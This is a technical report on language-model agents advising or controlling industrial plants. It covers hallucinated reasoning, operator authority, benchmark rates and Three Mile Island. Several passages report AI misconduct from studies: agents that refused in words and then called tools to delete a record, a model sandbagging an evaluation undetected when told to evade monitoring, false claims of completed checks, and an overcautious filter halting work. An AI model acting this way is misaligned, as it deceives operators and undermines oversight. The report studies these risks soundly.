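# Hallucination and Operator Authority in Industrial Plants That Use Language-Model Agents

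## Industrial control, its operators and language-model agents

Power stations, refineries and chemical plants run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, controllers adjust valves and pumps in response, and a small crew of operators supervises from a control room. In this report, "operator" means the person at the console, not the company that owns the site. In 2026, suppliers began offering these crews language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose what to look up and recommend. The models can reason plausibly from false premises, and operators who rely on them can become less able to decide for themselves. Both problems limit what a plant can safely delegate to the agents.

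### From the sensor to the control room

The basic unit of control is the loop. In a stirred reactor, for example, a liquid feed reacts and gives off heat in a tank with a mixer inside and cooling water running through a jacket around the wall. A sensor measures the temperature of the liquid. A controller compares the reading with its setpoint, the target value, say 80 °C, and opens the cooling valve further when the liquid is too hot. Most plants use a PID controller, whose output is the sum of three terms: one proportional to the present difference between reading and setpoint (the error), one to the error accumulated so far, and one to the rate at which the error is changing. Separate loops control the liquid level and the feed flow. Operators choose setpoints, start and stop equipment, and check whether the loops are holding their setpoints, but seldom move a valve directly.

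Controllers also run fixed logic for start-up sequences and shutdowns. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a single gas-turbine controller with 28,189 function blocks. Each block is a small operation such as a comparison, a timer or a true/false test, and a controller of this kind typically runs all its blocks every few tens of milliseconds.

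Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the hardware touching the process up to the office network. The description below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | Equipment | In the reactor example |
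|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors | The temperature sensor and the cooling valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The temperature controller |
| 2 | Local supervision: distributed control systems, operator screens | The console that shows alarms and accepts new setpoints |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian, a database of past measurements | Months of temperature and valve records |
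| 4–5 | Business networks | Production plans and maintenance orders |

### The protections

A control loop keeps the process near its target. Plants do not rely on it for safety, because the loop itself can fail. They add protections that act at successively worse conditions. With illustrative numbers for the reactor:

- At 85 °C an alarm sounds. It changes nothing in the process and only calls for the operator's attention.
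- The operator then has some minutes to find the cause and respond, often from a written procedure.
- At 92 °C an interlock closes the feed valve. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds, whatever setpoint the operator has chosen.
- At 98 °C the safety instrumented system acts. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state by cutting the feed and opening an emergency coolant supply.

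If the ordinary temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C, the control loop, the alarm and any interlock that shares the sensor all fail. The safety instrumented system still has a true reading because it uses its own sensor. Even a modest plant has many control and safety functions. The simulated acetone plant in *OperAItor* (2026), a test bed for language-model agents, has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety instrumented functions.

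An automatic shutdown, or trip, is safe but expensive. When an alarm sounds, the operator therefore tries to move the plant to a safe condition and keep it running before the interlock shuts it down. Research on language-model agents for fault recovery focuses mostly on the time between the alarm and the shutdown.

### A reactor that more cooling cannot help

Suppose deposits build up on the reactor's cooling surface, a fault engineers call fouling. Heat now crosses the wall less easily. The controller compensates by opening the cooling valve a little further each day, so the temperature stays at 80 °C and nobody notices. Eventually the valve is 97 percent open, the temperature reaches 86 °C and keeps rising, and the alarm sounds. The fault comes from *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which provides a simulated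 reactor for testing how agents respond to it.

Lowering the temperature setpoint is the tempting response, and it cannot work. Leaving aside the heat that the feed and product streams carry, the temperature T obeys

C · dT/dt = Q − U · A · (T − T_c)

Here C is the heat capacity of the contents, Q the heat that the reaction releases each second, A the area of the wall, T_c the temperature of the coolant, and U a measure of how readily heat crosses the wall. Fouling reduces U. The valve can only lower T_c, by sending more cold water through the jacket, and at 97 percent open it can add almost no more flow. The setpoint is not in the equation because it acts only through the valve. A new setpoint of 75 °C would open the valve the last 3 percent, and the temperature would keep climbing.

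Reducing the feed lowers Q because less reactant enters the tank. The effect is delayed, since the reactant already in the tank keeps reacting. This delay is dangerous because reaction speed grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while heat removal grows only linearly. Past a certain point, the reactor heats itself faster than the jacket can cool it.

The example is useful because the wrong answer looks ordinary. A setpoint of 75 °C is within the normal range, so a check on the number alone would pass it. To see the mistake, one has to know the valve position and what it implies.

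### Why plants want agents

An experienced operator would probably check the valve position and cut the feed. The argument for agents is that sometimes no experienced operator is at the console, or the one who is there has many other things to look at. Vimal Kapur, Honeywell's chief executive, says more generally that people in refineries can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Honeywell sells a proposed solution, but researchers with no product to sell describe much the same difficulties.

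In an alarm flood, a single fault sets off alarms faster than anyone can read them. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, point out that floods tend to coincide with rare faults, when operators are already short of time and experience. An agent could in principle sort the alarms and pick out the one that matters. There are other remedies, such as the operations-management software that a Romanian refinery used to cut its control-system alarms by more than 95 percent, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). A reduction that large suggests that most of the alarms had been of little use.

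A better reason to use a language model in particular is that the knowledge needed for a recovery is scattered across piping diagrams, cause-and-effect tables, control logic, interlock lists, operating limits and informal procedures. Much of it is prose or drawings that conventional software cannot search by meaning. At the gas power plants that Fu and Gabriel describe, the printed logic of one controller fills 6,979 pages. A senior engineer can take hours to trace the cause of a trip through such logic.

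Those senior engineers and operators are also leaving. Vyas and Mercangöz cite a forecast of 2.1 million unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States by 2030, though this covers all of manufacturing and is weak evidence about control rooms. When Honeywell (2026) announced a control-room product called Experion Cognition in June, it said that delegating work to agents would let less experienced operators run plants with the knowledge of "a seasoned veteran". But a plant that hires less experienced people because it has an agent will have operators who are less able to notice when the agent is wrong.

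The most persuasive reason to use a language-model agent is to help with faults that no fixed rule covers. Conventional fault-tolerant control gives certified, repeatable responses to the faults its designers anticipated. For other faults, someone has to work out a recovery from the available documents and trends. Vyas and colleagues argue that a language model adds most in these cases, and that it adds little where existing rules already cover the problem, where the range of faults is narrow, or where the process needs a reaction within milliseconds.

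### What an agent is, and how much access it has

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The model produces only text, but an agent combines it with ordinary software that can turn some of that text into actions. Xia (2026) describes the cycle in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. The software combines standing instructions, a task and current data into a prompt. The model writes a reply, and the software converts it into a fixed format that other programs can read, such as a database query or a command. If the agent works in several steps, the software adds the result of a query to the next prompt and the cycle repeats.

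In Xia's design, the agent reaches the plant through a digital twin, a model of the particular plant that is kept up to date with the plant's data. The twin supplies the plant's current state and functions that the agent may call. For the reactor, an agent might query the historian for the valve position, retrieve the fouling procedure, and finish with a short record giving a change in the feed-flow setpoint from 10 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A second run might end differently because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

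Whether that record appears on a screen or goes into a controller depends on the permissions of the surrounding software. Four degrees of access cover the main possibilities:

- Answering questions. The operator asks what could have caused the high-temperature alarm, and the agent explains.
- Proposing actions. The agent recommends a lower feed, and the operator enters the new setpoint at the console or ignores the advice.
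- Changing setpoints after approval. The agent prepares the change and writes it to the control system once the operator accepts.
- Acting alone. The agent lowers the feed itself, and the operator may learn of it afterwards.

An agent in advisory mode only answers questions or proposes actions. It can read plant data but cannot write to the control system, so an operator who accepts a proposal has to find the right loop and type the number, which gives them a moment to look at the valve. An approval button removes this small obstacle by letting the operator make the change with one click.

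### What is in use in late 2026

Fu and Gabriel's assistant is in use at two gas power plants, where it answers engineers' questions as they investigate trips and alarms. It has a read-only connection to the alarm server and the historian, which puts it lower in the hierarchy than levels 4 and 5, where CISA said in December 2025 that language models are typically found.

Products that propose actions to operators are now on sale, although the evidence about them comes from their sellers. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* reports that the company ControlRooms launched four troubleshooting agents in September 2026, one of which suggests solutions based on engineering documents and operating procedures. The company counts over 30 plants as live, but that total may include plants using its earlier software. Honeywell's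 Experion Operations Assistant went on sale in March after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, and Honeywell (2026) presents it as decision support. Emerson added agents to its engineering and production software on 1 December, according to Cassels (2026) in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*.

Some AI systems that advise control-room operators are not language models. In November 2026, Evonik described one at its Oxeno business, which trained models on more than a million simulated operating states and now shows operators in Marl and Antwerp the most efficient settings. Steam use per tonne fell by about six percent in the first applications, and the operator still makes the final decision. These results show that computer advice can make a chemical plant more efficient, but they are not evidence that a language model's advice is sound.

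No supplier or plant owner appears to have published an account of a language-model agent changing setpoints after approval at a working plant. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, include an approval step in a design for nuclear control rooms, but they tried it only on a simulator. The nearest commercial product, Honeywell's Forge Cognition, runs buildings. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous one. The company's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

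So far, language-model agents have acted alone only in simulations and laboratory experiments. Vyas and Mercangöz let OpenAI's GPT-4o models set the power of two small heaters on a teaching kit, a much simpler and safer system than an exothermic reactor. The models held a target temperature about as well as a PID controller did.

Borouge's plant at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi may be an exception. The petrochemical company reported in January 2026 that it had completed a trial of autonomous operations there (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). In its June announcement, Honeywell credits the system, Experion Cognition, with both recommendations and "automated decisions", but does not say whether a language model makes any of those decisions, which ones the system automates, or whether an operator can stop them before they are carried out. Until Honeywell or Borouge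 publishes those details, the trial cannot count as a case of a language-model agent running a plant.

### The two barriers

Some of this caution is about accuracy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, reports Venkatarayalu's remarks that customers demand 99.9999 percent while leading models "could be at 85%". Those are round numbers from a conference stage, but taken literally they mean one error in a million versus 150,000 in a million. An accuracy figure also doesn't show what kinds of error it counts, which matters a good deal in a control room. In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues named "hallucinated reasoning and weakened human authority" together as obstacles.

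Hallucination is output that is plausible but false, or that the evidence given to the model does not support. Hallucinated reasoning is a chain of inference whose conclusion depends on an invented claim. For example, an agent advising on the reactor might invent the claim that the cooling valve is 60 percent open and conclude that lowering the temperature setpoint will increase cooling. The conclusion follows from the invented valve position, so an operator who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong.

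Operator authority is the right to decide, together with the information, time, skill and willingness needed to use that right. An approval button protects only the right itself. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety-related information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment without AI. At the reactor, an operator who has followed the agent's advice for a year and has never dealt with fouling unaided could have a few minutes to decide whether 75 °C is appropriate.

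## How language models produce false reasoning about a plant

A language model generates the invented claims in its reasoning the same way it generates true ones, one small piece of text at a time.

### From the next token to a false conclusion

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, or a few digits. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes a language model as a probability model in which each token depends on all the tokens before it. The surrounding software picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

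Suppose the alarm has sounded at 86 °C. The agent's prompt contains the temperature trend, the 80 °C setpoint and the operating manual, but the query for the valve position has timed out. The model starts its diagnosis with the words "The cooling valve is currently". In manuals and incident reports, a position usually follows these words, and control valves are mostly in the middle of their range, so "60 percent open" is a likely continuation. "Unknown, because the query failed" would be true, but it is a less likely continuation because engineers seldom write it in reports.

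Once the invented figure is in the text, every later token depends on it just as it does on the measured temperature, and nothing marks which number is made up. A valve at 60 percent has capacity to spare, so the text continues with a recommendation for more cooling and then a setpoint of 75 °C. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination identified by earlier research.

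A different failure occurs if the historian does return 97 percent and the model writes 60 anyway. Researchers call an output that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and an output that the prompt cannot confirm an extrinsic one. Recent models seem to produce far fewer intrinsic hallucinations than extrinsic ones. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, gives GPT-5 a rate of 25.15 percent for factual errors and 0.73 percent for faithfulness errors, a term that usually means departures from the prompt. This difference is a reason to put the valve reading in the prompt, though answering quiz questions is very different from interpreting live trends.

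The prompt matters so much because it is the model's only contact with the equipment. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) lists this lack of real-world grounding among the problems that arise when generative models move from chat to physical systems.

### Five kinds of false step

The invented valve position is one of several errors a language model can make about the reactor. The five below come from working through this single example, not from a study of real plants, and one answer can contain several of them.

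| Error | What the agent writes | What is true | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented component | "Start the standby coolant pump." | The reactor has only one coolant pump | The equipment list |
| Invented connection | "Emergency coolant flows once the cooling valve is fully open." | Only the safety instrumented system opens that supply, at 98 °C | The cause-and-effect table |
| Misread plant state | "The cooling valve is 60 percent open." | It was at 60 percent months ago and is now at 97 | A current reading with its time |
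| Wrong cause | "The cooling water is too warm." | Deposits on the wall hold back the heat | The water's inlet temperature and months of valve records |
| Physically impossible action | "Raise the coolant flow by 20 percent." | The valve can add almost no more flow | A calculation or simulation |

An invented component often has a convincing name because plants number their equipment by a pattern. If a pump P-101A exists, P-101B sounds like its spare. Language models make the same error when they recommend software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers from each of five models and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the package names in them were invented. The best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. None of the five is among the strongest models now available, but the result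 suggests that this error does not automatically become rarer with each new generation.

An invented connection is harder to catch, because a search for either item's name succeeds. It could also be more dangerous at the reactor, because an operator who believes that emergency coolant is about to flow may wait for it, when it will not flow until the temperature reaches 98 °C.

An agent can name the wrong cause even when every reading in its answer is correct. A richer feed, a fouled wall and warm cooling water would each raise the temperature and make the controller open the cooling valve further, so a high temperature and an open valve fit all three equally well. An agent that names warm cooling water as the cause from these readings alone has gone beyond its evidence, and the operator may spend the next few minutes calling the people who run the cooling tower. Data from the historian could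 help distinguish the causes, because fouling opens the valve over weeks.

A physically impossible action can pass simple software checks, as the 75 °C setpoint would. The request for 20 percent more coolant could pass because it refers to a real loop, uses the right unit and contains a sensible number.

### A proof that some errors are unavoidable

Better models make fewer of these errors, but Xu and colleagues argue that no model can avoid them all, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

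They replace the real world with a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to every possible input. The model is also a function, h, and the only requirement is that a computer can calculate it. By their definition the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, at least one input remains on which h and f disagree. The proof then takes four steps:

1. List the models under consideration at every stage of training: h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A model that has seen ten examples and the same model after eleven count as two entries.
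2. List every possible input: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Imagine a table that holds the answer of every entry to every input.
4. Build f down the diagonal. Let f(s₀) be anything except h₀'s answer to s₀, let f(s₁) be anything except h₁'s answer to s₁, and continue in the same way.

Every entry is now wrong on at least one input. If the fourth step instead makes f(sᵢ) differ from the answers of all entries up to hᵢ, every entry is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The training stages of a single model also form such a list, so the result covers any computable model.

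The proof gives no error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be a negligible share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the first million whole numbers. The proof also defines the correct answers after the models are fixed, choosing them to contradict the models. It therefore shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it errs, but not that it errs about this reactor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover hallucinations on problems a model can compute, and copying a valve position from a database is one of those problems.

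The theory is more relevant to plant practice when an answer is hard to compute. An engineer might ask whether any combination of sensor states could make a block of control logic trip the turbine. For logic without timers or memory, this is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which Xu and colleagues list among hallucination-prone tasks. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method solves every case, so a model that always answers quickly must sometimes be wrong.

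In their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates. Strictly, their definition leaves no room for "I don't know", because f allows only one correct output. The diagonal argument works by contradicting an answer, so a model may decline any number of questions, but as soon as it answers one from outside its training data, some f makes that answer wrong. They also say that the theorem does not apply to a model that draws on an outside database, as an agent connected to a historian does.

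Kalai and colleagues reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a simple counterexample. A program that had a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be little help during an unfamiliar fault, which is when operators most want an agent.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes proving that hallucinations exist from bounding their rate. Kalai and colleagues bound the rate for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

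Their starting point is that producing a correct answer is at least as hard as recognising one. Picture a quiz in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and half are plausible errors drawn at random. The base model can serve as the judge: an answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. (If that number varies between questions, the smallest one sets the threshold.) Let err_iiv be the share of quiz items that this judge gets wrong, where "iiv" stands for "Is It Valid". Then

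err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are errors. For a question c, |V_c| is the number of valid answers and |E_c| is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the total the training text gives them.

Suppose each question asks for the day of the year when a particular pump had its last overhaul. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judge gets 10 percent of the quiz wrong, the model's own error rate is at least 19 percent minus δ.

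The inequality assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model. Real text contains many mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect it to produce higher error rates. The bound is informative only when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in a base model, because if scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would fit the training text better, training has not reached its optimum. Later training often disturbs this calibration, so the bound does not apply directly to the assistants that suppliers build into control-room products.

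A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model's error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and two corrections from this lower bound. One correction is (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples, which is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the bound is weak for small collections of documents.

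Plants have many facts of this sort. The reactor's interlock closes the feed valve at 92 °C, but that number can't be derived from general laws and may exist only in one document that no model was trained on. General knowledge can also make a wrong number harder to spot, because interlocks usually act a few degrees above the alarm and an invented 90 °C would look reasonable.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit that it lacks such a number, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models fail to learn this because of how developers score them. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting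 t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 9, or −7 points, on average.

The second rule is much closer to conditions in a control room. If the answer is "I cannot see the valve position," the operator only has to glance at the console, but a confident wrong answer can use up the minutes before the interlock acts. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not test the effect of changing the scoring, but the differences between current models fit their explanation fairly well.

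### How often current models hallucinate

The most widely reported hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to engineering. The company calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often users receive false answers overall.

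The current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how far accuracy and hallucination rate can diverge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 67. About 12 of every 100 answers were therefore wrong, more than half of the 21 that the model failed to get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, so at most 4 of every 100 answers can have been wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 percent, so a low rate evidently depends more on a model's readiness to decline to answer than on its knowledge.

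Developers can change that readiness substantially. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Anthropic reports a change in the opposite direction for its Mythos 5.1 model, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score.

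A model that withholds an answer has not always recognised its own uncertainty. On the long reasoning problems of *Relay-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer usable answers than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only one of those answers was wrong. But it also halted on every problem in an encoded group, apparently because of an overcautious safety filter.

Hallucination depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no hallucinations, while OpenAI's older o3 produced nine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced none but made one critical mistake, so an answer without hallucinations can still be dangerous.

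The best figures for everyday use are about a year old. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5 percent of its claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8 percent of its responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in a set of conversations where users had complained about mistakes.

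The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *HalluScore*, questions with a false premise led every model into errors. If an operator asks "The valve is only 60 percent open, so how far should I lower the setpoint?" when the valve is not 60 percent open, the model may give a helpful-sounding answer based on that error.

None of these tests included questions about a plant. Their results range from no hallucinations in stroke care to 12 wrong answers in 100 on difficult facts, so the rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. A plant's staff would need to measure the rate for their own equipment, documents and faults.

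### Whether the explanation reflects what drove the answer

Agents usually give reasons with their advice, and many models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Next-token prediction does not guarantee that either text records how the model reached its conclusion. If the agent writes "lower the setpoint to 75 °C" first and the reasons second, the reasons cannot have produced the setpoint. If the reasons come first, they can influence the setpoint, but so can everything else in the prompt and the training.

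The available evidence comes from tests of misconduct and oversight, not from control rooms. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gave seven models access to a patient database and asked them to delete a record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six then called their tools anyway, and in one run the agent read the database and wrote code to remove the record. The models were old, and each attempted the task only once in this setting, but the result shows that what a model writes need not determine what it does next.

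Even a newer model's written reasoning can leave out what determined the outcome. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. Because the testers had asked for concealment, these results do not show that Astra's everyday explanations are false.

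False reports of completed work are a more immediate concern for an operator. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to make a model claim actions or checks it had not carried out. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made these false claims four times as often as Astra. In another test the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Astra is clearly better, but OpenAI ran both tests because a model can report that it checked something, such as a valve position, when it did not.

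When a colleague says that the valve is at 60 percent, the operator can usually assume that the colleague looked at it. An agent may say the same thing without having a reading, and the operator can't tell this from the sentence. The agent's advice and its explanation of that advice come from the same model and the same prompt, so an error in one tends to reappear in the other, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

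An agent's explanation is useful as evidence that its answer is right only if wrong answers tend to come with less convincing explanations. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time, and it writes a convincing explanation for 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the advice is right from 80 percent to about 81 percent. The operator would learn far more by checking the valve position on the console.

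### Agents that lose track of what they have done

An agent that works in several steps can also be wrong about its own progress. Yu and colleagues studied this in the same experiment, using DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B. Each model could read and write files and run Python code, for at most ten turns per task.

Two of the four tasks were dilemmas, such as moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child. The third was the request to delete a record, and the fourth was a harmless request to calculate an average profit. Yu and colleagues counted a run as a livelock, meaning activity without progress, if the agent made the same tool call with the same content at least three times in a row.

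When the models went straight to work, 9 of the 28 runs ended in livelock. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 had three each, Qwen-2.5 had two, DeepSeek-V3 had one, and the other three models had none. Five of the nine livelocks came from the dilemmas, three from the deletion request and one from the harmless calculation. Yu and colleagues describe a harmless run in which the agent found the correct average early, then kept rereading the file and recalculating the average until it ran out of turns.

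They call this behaviour operational hallucination, a term that describes what the agent does, not a false belief inside the model. They attribute it to the software, which adds each result to the prompt but keeps no authoritative record of what is finished. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such a record and running the agents again. They also switched off the randomness in the models' output, which may itself have encouraged repetition.

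The numbers are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. All seven models are far behind current ones, and each ran each of the four tasks only once, so one different outcome would change a model's rate on the deletion task from zero to 100 percent. Eight of the nine livelocks also arose in tasks that the agent should have refused, a situation that is unusual for a plant assistant.

The failure is still worth designing against because its consequences depend on what the agent repeats. Repeating a historian query only wastes time, and sending "set the feed to 7 cubic metres per hour" three times has the same effect as sending it once. But sending "reduce the feed by 3" three times takes the flow from 10 to 7, then to 4, then to 1. The reactor's delayed response makes this mistake more likely, since the temperature may keep rising after a correct first cut. Without a record of its own commands,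 the agent cannot tell a slow response from a command that never arrived.

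## Why a false output is more dangerous in a plant

A reader can look up a date that a chatbot invents, and the mistake changes nothing in the meantime, but when an operator acts on an invented valve position, the reactor keeps getting hotter. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes that the main concern is an unsafe answer when an agent only advises, and an unsafe process condition when it has control. Koelemij adds that advice also affects the process once operators act on it. An advisory agent can therefore still lead to physical harm, though less directly.

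### What the process adds to a mistake

Suppose the fouled reactor warms by 1 °C a minute after the alarm. At 86 °C the operator has six minutes before the interlock closes the feed valve at 92 °C. The agent recommends a setpoint of 75 °C. The operator enters it and waits three minutes for an effect, which is reasonable because the process responds slowly. The temperature is now 89 °C, and the bad advice has used up half of the operator's time, though it added no heat. Cutting the feed is still the right move, but it takes effect slowly, so the interlock may well act anyway.

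Nobody can undo the result the way a developer restores a deleted file. A trip can stop production for hours, and if every protection fails, a runaway reaction can burst the vessel. Advice that was good when the readings showed 86 °C may also be wrong by the time the operator carries it out at 90 °C, so Koelemij treats the age of the data as a safety matter even when the data are genuine.

A change to one piece of equipment also affects the equipment connected to it. If the operator cuts the reactor's feed, the tank upstream starts to fill and the distillation column downstream runs short. If two reactors draw on the same cooling-water main, more water for one can mean less for the other. An agent that reasons only about the reactor could therefore give good advice for the reactor that causes problems elsewhere in the plant. Koelemij also warns of sequences whose steps are each acceptable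 alone but unsafe together, which checking each step separately would miss.

Agents are most useful in abnormal events, but models have probably learned least about these events because they are rare at any one plant and companies publish few detailed records of them. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, judges that diagnosis by agents is not yet reliable enough for industry. The laboratory work Zhang cites dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models. The lack of field evidence is a stronger reason for doubt. In a survey that Zhang also cites, only 9.1 percent of industrial agent systems came with deployment-oriented evidence.

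A false output can do harm without reaching the control system. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey by the company Tradesafe in which 20 percent of workers had seen an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-written safety document. The survey covers many kinds of workplaces and cannot show that the errors caused the outcomes.

### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at a commercial nuclear power station in the United States began with a routine fault early on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was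 closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. Loss of power should have closed the valve, so the light in effect indicated a command to close, but the crew took it to show the valve's actual position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists this among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position. An agent would make the same mistake if it sent a lower feed setpoint and then reported that the feed had fallen.

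The crew's next decisions made sense if the valve was closed. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was high, which they took to mean that the core had plenty of water. Emergency pumps started automatically, and the crew cut back the flow because they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely. Water was still escaping through the valve, and the core overheated and partly melted.

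There were signs that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285 °F (141 °C), and one emergency procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the crew had another explanation for the heat. Alarms also made it hard for them to reconsider. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes before someone closed a backup valve.

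The operators on duty were licensed, but the Kemeny Commission found that their training had left them unprepared. A better-trained crew might have realised that the indicator light was misleading. Even so, the accident shows how operators who reason sensibly from a false picture of the plant can turn down a protection that is working. The NRC reports no detectable health effects, but the reactor never ran again.

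An agent might have helped that night by linking the heat in the pipe to the valve. It might also have trusted the light, attributed the heat to the old leak, and given the crew a fluent argument for what they already believed.

### Small error rates over many steps

An agent usually has to get many things right in a row. Diagnosing the fouled reactor might take thirty steps, such as choosing a query, reading a value and comparing it with a limit. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. For 99 percent of diagnoses to be free of errors, each step could fail only about once in 3,000 times. The agent may correct some of its errors along the way, so more than 74 percent of its diagnoses could be correct.

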